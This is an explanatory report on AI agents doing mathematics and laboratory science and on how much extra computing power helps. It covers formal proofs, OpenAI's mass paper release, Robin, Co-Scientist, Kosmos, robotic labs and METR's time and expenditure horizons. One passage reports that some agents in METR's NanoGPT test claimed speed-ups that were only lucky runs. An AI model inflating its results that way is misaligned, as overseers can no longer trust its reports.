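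### What a proof assistant can settle

Passing Lean's check is much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than a referee's opinion, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about and that the paper gives the same argument as the code.

In the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean proof apparently differs from the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed this in October. Hansen believes that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, so the result looks likely to stand. The mathematicians NPR interviewed thought the 166-page paper technically correct, but so hard to read that they had learned very little from it.

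On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, which have been checked much less. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It did not publish the prompts. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, part of the release is closer to self-chosen research than the Navier–Stokes proof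 is.

About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated all three. It also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Checking the rest will be slow, partly because the papers are poorly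 written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually done a useful literature search. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems.

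Since then, AI companies and their staff have announced larger results that almost nobody can check by reading. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Such a proof would settle half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and accepted the proof on 10 November, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version.

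Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so the agents had a plan to follow. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have completed the proof by the 1990s. If so, the agents mainly supplied a lot of skilled labour, which extra chips should be good at supplying. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

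Ten days later, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, skilled forecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Because a professional mathematician worked with the model, this proof is weaker evidence about what agents can do alone. Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day, but nobody outside their team had checked it at the time, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

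### How many attempts a success takes

A verified proof shows that a system can prove at least one theorem of that difficulty. It does not show how often the system succeeds or what its typical work is like, because companies usually announce their successes. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a total cost of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find ten solutions. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent money on without finding a solution.

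Some tests use a list of problems set in advance. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten research problems from their own unpublished work, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* reports that the company's chief scientist thought at least five of the answers were probably right, after withdrawing a claim to a sixth.

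The October release gives a rougher figure of 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or about one group for every eleven problems. This is not a success rate, because one group can cover several problems and OpenAI left out solutions it considered minor. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 problems that were open when Epoch AI chose them. AI systems solved two of them, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. Success rates in these tests range from 3 per cent to about half, and much of the difference must come from the choice of problems.

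| Work | Computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results, summer 2026 | Tokens worth about $2,000 in total, for the solutions alone | 10 results, number of failures unknown |
| OpenAI's October release | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result | 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems |
| Fluids without viscosity | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours | 1 proof |
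| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents at once, 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours | 1 proof |
| FrontierMath Erdős, fixed budget | Up to $300 or 72 hours per problem | 2 of 68 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | More than $220,000 | Reportedly 5 of 68 |

The Erdős set provides the most direct evidence of how results increase with spending. One attempt at each of the 68 problems on the fixed budget costs at most $20,400 and solved two problems. All the attempts together cost more than ten times as much and solved five. If the number of solutions grew as a power of spending, the exponent would be about 0.4 or less, not far from the 0.5 used earlier to illustrate duplicated research. The comparison is only suggestive, because so few problems were solved and the attempts may have differed in more than their cost.

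OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports. Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs may be quite different, since the internal model was not Astra.

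If 500,000 tokens are equivalent to a researcher's working day, as Chan and colleagues assumed, the agents' tokens amount to 260,000 days of work, or about a thousand years for one person. Few people would think the problem needed a thousand more years of expert work, given how close mathematicians already were. Either the agents duplicated a lot of effort, or a day of an agent's work on a problem like this is worth much less than an expert's. For the same reason, estimates that a company could run millions of AI researchers should probably be much lower.

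A better model can matter more than a bigger budget. Each of the October results took little computing power, while spending hundreds of dollars per problem on the Erdős set achieved little. The problems were different, so the comparison is not a fair test, but it is consistent with the earlier estimate that one strong model can be worth many copies of a weaker one. Only companies that can afford to train strong models have access to them before release.

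The figure of three hours per result may also leave out much of the computing power used. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* mentions speculation that the October papers are a by-product of training. Developers train models by rewarding them for answers that a computer can verify, and unsolved problems make very hard exercises. If the speculation is right, the same computing power improved the model and produced new mathematics, so a company would not have to choose between the two.

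### Research without an automatic check

Much of AI research cannot be checked by a proof assistant, and often it has no obvious score. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, but not yet published, so the agent could not look up the answers. They gave it the central question of each paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' original authors, who knew the problems better than ordinary referees would, then graded its work.

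The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help. It made no substantial progress on either research question, and the authors rejected both papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question they have already worked on. But if agents generally can do the engineering but can't make substantial progress on the research questions, a company gains much less from running more of them.

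*Into the Unknown* (2026) found the same weakness across more problems. Nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, and none of the 135 submissions met every requirement that the scientists had set. Under a more forgiving rule, which allowed agents to miss up to a tenth of the requirements in each category, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 submissions passed, as did three each from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Five of the nine agents still had no passing submissions. Apart from missing deliverables, the most common failure was not following the required method or protocol, which occurred in 120 submissions. The analysis or explanation was inadequate in 104. Stronger models came closer to meeting the requirements, so better training may fix some of these failures.

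The largest experiment of this type took place on alphaXiv, a platform where researchers discuss papers that have not been peer reviewed. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*. People set the general directions, supplied the computing power and limited what the agents could spend on running models. The agents came up with the hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and criticised each other's plans. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. Its reviewers reran experiments from the original data and caught errors that they could not have seen by reading the manuscripts.

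Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with recent papers by people, without knowing which were which. For experimental rigour, they gave the agents an average of 9.02 out of 10 and the people 7.00. People scored higher on novelty (7.45 to 7.05) and significance (7.34 to 7.04). AI judges may reward the thorough style in which agents write, which could explain some of the difference in rigour. The differences in novelty and significance are small and may not mean much.

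However, the agents often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of such systems, similarly found that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. After the experiment, people still had to go through the agents' publications and decide which results deserved attention.

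## Research done by AI with laboratory experiments

A computer can check a formal proof in hours, but testing an idea in biology, chemistry or materials science usually means waiting for a physical experiment. Agents can already do much of the thinking in these fields, including choosing experiments and analysing the results. How much more research this produces depends on what share of research time goes into thinking rather than running experiments.

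Robots have long done simple experiments quickly. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, could start about 1,000 new experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) credits it with identifying twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions in yeast. People later confirmed its conclusions by hand, as *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* notes. Its successor, Eve, tested possible drugs and used the results to decide which compounds to test next. Its most significant discovery, according to *Automating the practice of science*, was that triclosan, an antimicrobial ingredient in toothpaste, may work against malaria. Systems that use LLMs need much less preparation than Adam and Eve did, and can start from little more than the name of a disease.

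### Ideas for people to test

Robin, a system from the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse, looks for existing drugs that might treat a disease. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might be behind the disease. It chose one involving a layer of cells at the back of the eye that keeps the retina healthy by swallowing waste, and suggested a laboratory test of how much the cells swallow. It then reviewed about 400 papers on the subject, proposed 30 treatments and ranked them.

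The researchers tested the top five. They gave the cells fluorescent beads to swallow instead of the retinal material Robin had suggested, because the beads were easier to get. Then they uploaded the measurements, and Robin's data-analysis agent found that a compound called Y-27632 had worked. Robin suggested checking which genes the compound affected. It also proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

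Robin found that treated cells swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated cells, while a person who analysed the same data found 1.75 times as much. Both analyses show that the drug had an effect. The reason for the gap is unclear, because the only difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe is a correction for background light, which proved minimal. Robin also depended on experts to write the instructions for its data analysis.

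By the time *Nature* published the work in May 2026, the team had also tested Robin's ideas in cells taken directly from human eyes, and Robin had proposed an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*). Nobody has yet shown that either drug helps patients with the disease. Robin's idea was also not entirely new. One paper in its search had already reported that Y-27632 helps some of these cells swallow more, and Robin connected that result to the disease. FutureHouse concedes in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that this is not yet a "move-37" moment, meaning a bold leap like one DeepMind's AlphaGo made in a game of Go.

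Google's Co-Scientist, which appeared in the same issue of *Nature*, focuses on hypotheses. A scientist gives it a research goal, and groups of agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in pairs and improve the best ones. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used it to search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. Cancer specialists reviewed its 30 best suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and chose five to test. Three of them slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. However, at least one of the three, binimetinib, had already shown little benefit in a trial in patients with advanced disease. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in treatment.

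The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia even in a laboratory. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, worked in some cells. It had half its full effect at 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive type of leukaemia cell, compared with 180 nanomolar in the non-leukaemia control cells. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect them would harm the control cells even more.

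Co-Scientist also suggested three targets for drugs against liver scarring. Two of the three drugs researchers tested reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown in a laboratory. A group at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. The group had already found the answer but had not published it. In two days, Co-Scientist ranked the same answer first. This is good evidence that it can produce a correct hypothesis, though the group already knew how to phrase the question and that it had an answer.

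More computing power seems to improve Co-Scientist's hypotheses. Across 203 research goals, their ratings rose throughout each run and showed no sign of levelling off, but these ratings came from the system's own tournament. Experts preferred its finished work to that of other models on 11 goals, though this does not show whether hypotheses from late in a run are more likely to succeed in a laboratory than early ones. Gottweis and colleagues found that newer reasoning models could compete with Co-Scientist while using much less computing power. People could test only a handful of the system's suggestions, however long it ran.

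### More findings from data that already exist

Kosmos avoids the wait for experiments by working on data that people have already collected. It comes from Edison Scientific, which employs several of Robin's creators. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten data-analysis and reading tasks to agents that work in parallel, then adds their results to a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, the agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code per run.

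*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents seven discoveries, and an expert checked each one with a separate analysis. Three match existing human findings, and four add something new, such as statistical evidence that the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. One of the three concerns mice that suffered less brain damage when scientists cooled them. The AI system received the scientists' measurements and reached the same conclusion as they had, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Because both analyses used the same data, the match shows that the system analysed the data well but does not independently confirm the biology.

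Kosmos then tried to rule out another explanation, that the brains were making these building blocks from scratch. It could not do so conclusively, because doing so required measurements over time and the scientists had measured the chemicals at a single moment. More computing power would not have helped, because someone would have to cool more mice to get those measurements.

Mitchener and colleagues also report that the number of valuable findings rises linearly with the number of cycles. If this held generally, it would be strong evidence for the value of computing power, but it is thinly supported. Seven academic groups that collaborated on the project judged the findings, and some of the collaborators are co-authors of the paper. They judged the results after 5, 10 and 20 cycles. Three points are too few to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve, and nobody tested what happens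 after cycle 20.

Even with a linear rise, four times the cycles can give fewer than four times the findings. For example, a run that produced six valuable findings by cycle 5 and two more every five cycles after that would have twelve by cycle 20, only twice as many. The same groups' estimates of how long the work would have taken them also roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20. If output is proportional to computing power raised to some exponent, this implies an exponent of about 0.5, the figure used earlier to illustrate duplicated research.

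Some of the findings will also be wrong. Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and could confirm 79.4 per cent of them. Statements about data analysis were the most accurate, at 85.5 per cent, while only 57.9 per cent of the statements that combined results into an interpretation were accurate. Scientists often want the interpretations most, and testing them may well require a new experiment.

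Still, a lot of scientific data has never been thoroughly analysed. The academic groups estimated that a 20-cycle run did work that would have taken them about six months. A second estimate, which allows 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, gives about four months. Even if the true figure is much lower, an organisation with more chips could analyse more datasets at once, though this advantage lasts only as long as useful datasets remain.

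### Robots that do the experiments

King and his colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have connected an LLM to laboratory robots. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, reports the work. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how the system works. The researchers assembled about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology, and a logic program searched these for patterns. Together with chemical measurements, the patterns led to 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers selected hypotheses about five of these amino acids. The LLM designed the experiments and turned them into instructions for the robots, which handled the liquids, grew the yeast and took samples.

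Several predictions failed. Arginine, for example, did not protect yeast from lithium. Glutamate did not protect yeast from formic acid in the way the system had predicted, but the measurements from that experiment led the system to propose testing a related chemical, aminoadipate. Yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7 per cent better for each additional millimolar of aminoadipate. The discovery is small, but the researchers say that nobody had shown this effect before.

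People still decided what the system should study, moved sample plates between machines and refilled supplies. The system generated 1,933 hypotheses, far more than the laboratory tested. Extra chips could have raised that number to 19,330, but the robots would not have tested any more of them.

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders that might be useful as materials. Its researchers chose target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed how to make each one, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and other software identified the product from its X-ray pattern. When an attempt failed, the system proposed a different recipe. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days.

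In 2024 a group of chemists, including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London, reexamined the X-ray patterns and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The automated analysis had made mistakes, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known ones whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the calculations assumed. If software misreads the results, running experiments faster also produces errors faster, and people have to spend time finding them.

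### A disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. Its AI agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, deciding for themselves which leads to follow. They found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes. According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, they narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each.

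One of these systems, found in viruses that infect bacteria, has a row of short DNA repeats next to the enzyme's gene. This layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. They do not yet know what the system does, and other scientists have not reviewed the results. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, said in remarks released by Anthropic that the finding deserves further investigation.

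Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. A few days later, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen questioned how independent the discovery was. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work.

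If Claude received information from those conversations, it had help. But it could also have found the system independently, because the DNA sequences were in public databases and other people were searching them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The Copenhagen group's account makes the discovery less original but the system more likely to be real, since another team had noticed it and thought it worth studying.

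The search needed little computing power. It used 210 million tokens, about a six-hundredth of the output tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At the price Willison used for that proof, they would cost about $10,000, and probably less, since the agents must have read many of them rather than written them. Many university laboratories could afford that. Anthropic could also test the result quickly because it had its own laboratory, which it says this way of working required. The search took less than a day, but working out what the enzyme does may take much longer.

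### How much time faster thinking saves

Suppose that a project takes 100 days, with 30 spent on thinking (reading, planning, analysing and writing) and 70 on experiments. If agents make the thinking instant, the project still takes 70 days, so it goes 100 ÷ 70, or 1.4, times as fast. This is an illustration, and real shares vary a lot. More generally, if agents think s times as fast as people, the project goes faster by a factor of

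1 ÷ (0.3/s + 0.7)

Suppose that lab B has enough chips for its agents to think ten times as fast as people, and that lab A has ten times the computing power, so its agents can think a hundred times as fast. Lab B finishes in 73 days and lab A in just over 70, so the tenfold computing advantage makes the project 4 per cent faster.

Lab A could instead use its chips to run ten times as many projects. But each project needs a laboratory, and if both companies have the same number of robots, technicians and incubators, Lab A will soon have more ideas than it can test. To benefit from its extra chips, it would also need more laboratories, which take time to build and staff.

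In Robin's experiments, the cells had to grow until they covered the bottom of their container and then mature for another seven days before the researchers could give them a drug. The test itself took about four hours. A better model could have analysed the measurements more quickly, but the next batch of cells would still have needed more than a week to grow and mature.

### Fewer experiments, and faster ones

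The calculation assumes that better thinking leaves the number of experiments unchanged. If the 70 days consist of five rounds of 14 days and agents choose experiments so well that two rounds are enough, the project takes 28 days with instant thinking. Robots or simulation might also shorten each round.

| Change to the 100-day project | Days left | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking ten times as fast | 73 | 1.4 |
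| Thinking instant | 70 | 1.4 |
| Thinking instant, experiments twice as fast | 35 | 2.9 |
| Thinking instant, two rounds instead of five | 28 | 3.6 |
| Thinking instant, two rounds, experiments twice as fast | 14 | 7.1 |

Computing power is therefore worth much more if it reduces the number of experiments than if it only speeds up the work between them.

There is some evidence that it can. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* notes that King's first robot scientist did significantly better when it chose experiments for how much they would reveal than when it chose them at random. Random choice is a weak comparison, though, since no competent biologist picks experiments that way. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) applies the same idea with an LLM, using statistics to find experiments that let it learn a mechanism from less data. At Chalmers, the system proposed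 testing whether proline protects yeast from formic acid, then found in its own records that earlier experiments had already answered the question, which saved a laboratory run. Robin's best drug came from its second round, after it had seen the results of the first. None of this shows that agents need fewer rounds than good scientists do, which the fourth row of the table requires.

Simulation has had at least one very large success, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its parts. King notes that its database covers more than 200 million proteins. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so here computing power has replaced a great many experiments. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of shapes that laboratories had determined over decades. No comparable collection exists for most questions about cells or patients,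 and creating one would require new experiments.

Robotic laboratories can work through the night and run many experiments at once. WormBot-AI, which studies ageing in worms, can test thousands of treatments a year, according to *Automating the practice of science*. Such robots increase the number of experiments much more than they shorten each one, because a study of lifespan lasts as long as the worms live. They are therefore more useful for problems with many independent candidates, such as a long list of possible drugs, than for problems where each experiment depends on the result of the last.

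Robots also have to be connected to the agents to be useful. Robin outlines an experiment, but a person has to turn the outline into exact instructions. Clinical Laboratory International reports that both the Robin and the Co-Scientist papers call for closer links to automated laboratories and better access to negative and unpublished results. Agents with access to records of failed experiments could avoid repeating them, so a company with its own laboratory records could have an advantage that a rival with more chips would lack.

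Drugs take the longest to test, because tests in animals and people have to follow the tests in cells. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) says that the treatments Robin proposed still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites a project that got further, in which AI picked a protein called TNIK as a target and the resulting treatment reached phase 2 trials, where doctors look for signs that it works in patients. Agents might help to choose better candidates for such trials, which would save the years now spent on drugs that fail. But more computing power will not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year to find out whether a treatment works.

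## Controlled tests of AI researchers against people

Case reports provide little evidence of how much human research an agent can replace. In a controlled test, researchers set the task and the scoring in advance, then compare the agent with people who do the same work. These tests are easiest to run in software and AI research, where a program can often score the result.

Many of the most detailed tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some measure how hard a task an agent can do, while others measure how much more it achieves when someone spends more on it. The second kind matters more for the value of computing power.

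### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means the time that a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve for the probability of success, P:

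P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person three hours.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50 per cent success rate is an average over very uneven results. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

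METR's human testers knew little about each task beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. The switch raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 per cent.

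Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly every task in the set. To estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it had few long ones. For many of the long tasks, METR also had only a guess at how long a person would take. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

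To solve this, METR added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. It published the new tests on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, and had considered 40 hours a fairly high outcome.

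The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. Individual horizons, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were systematically fast or slow, and counting the testers' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

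Some tenfold increases in time horizon on METR's chart are easier to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this should not distort the recent trend much.

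### Tests of judgement

METR's November tests included tasks from AI research that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

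A likely reason is that developers cannot easily reward a model for success that is vague or takes months to confirm, and success in choosing a research direction is both vague and slow to confirm. Agents showed the same weakness in the earlier test on unpublished NeurIPS papers.

Anthropic has reported a better result for a narrower kind of judgement. In its test of research decisions, the model chose better than the human researcher in 64 per cent of cases. Chan and colleagues cite this as evidence that AI can, "in some situations", predict more accurately than experts which next steps are worth taking. Someone choosing the next step in an existing project already has a goal and some results to work from, whereas METR's models had to decide for themselves what would be worth measuring.

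Chan and colleagues note that agents have also beaten experts at an entire AI safety problem. Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision, described earlier, cost about $22.50 per hour of agent time, roughly a seventh of the $150 per hour that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher. An hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio does not show how much cheaper the research was. The agents also had a score that showed whether each experiment had helped.

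In another test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains an AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The best model's speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. That is very fast progress between models, but a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code leaves a great deal of room for improvement. A company's own training code probably leaves less, because experts have already worked on it for years.

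### How much spending on agents matches spending on people

A company choosing between chips and staff would want to know what each achieves for the same money. METR (2026) proposed a measure of this in July, the expenditure horizon. It applies to problems with a continuous score, such as the speed of a program. At small budgets agents tend to improve the score more than people do, and at large budgets people tend to do better. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two are equal. If A(x) is the improvement from spending x dollars on agents, and H(x) is the improvement from spending the same on people, it is the value of x above zero at which

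A(x) = H(x)

METR counts agents' tokens and the computing power for their experiments as part of the budget. If agents were ahead at every budget, the two curves would never cross, so there would be no expenditure horizon. METR points out that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have eight H100 chips, and their model must reach a fixed accuracy at predicting text it has not seen. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Progress has been steady, and verifying a new record takes fairly little computing time. Some of the ideas are useful elsewhere. Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, began as a way to speed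 up NanoGPT, and developers now use it for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

To estimate what people's improvements cost, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants about six of their records. The six had taken about 140 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and related discussion. Its estimates for the six records were too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

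The real cost is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the published research that contestants build on and the around 500 hours that one of the two had spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas in general. METR ignored the cost of their chips because it was small, at $3,000 to $4,000 per contestant for all their records. One of them told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

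METR then ran six models as agents. Each started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s, run many experiments at once, and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR then took each solution for which an agent claimed progress and reran it at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no improvements and had mistaken lucky runs for progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

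The two best models were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5, at about 1 per cent. At METR's rate, people paid $10,000 would make it 4 per cent faster. So with $3,300 to spend, Opus 4.8 did as well as a person, but with $10,000, people would do far better.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its setup encouraged the agents to waste computing power. A better setup would make each gain cheaper, but METR doubts it would dramatically change the expenditure horizon or let the agents find much larger gains.

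The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs, as METR shows by trying other values.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Claude Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon | GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents' results are the same in every row, but for Opus 4.8, a tenfold increase in the assumed human cost raises the horizon 120-fold. The agents' gains level off, so a small change in the slope of the human line moves the crossing point a long way. The measure is better for comparing models on one problem than for deciding how many researchers a company could replace.

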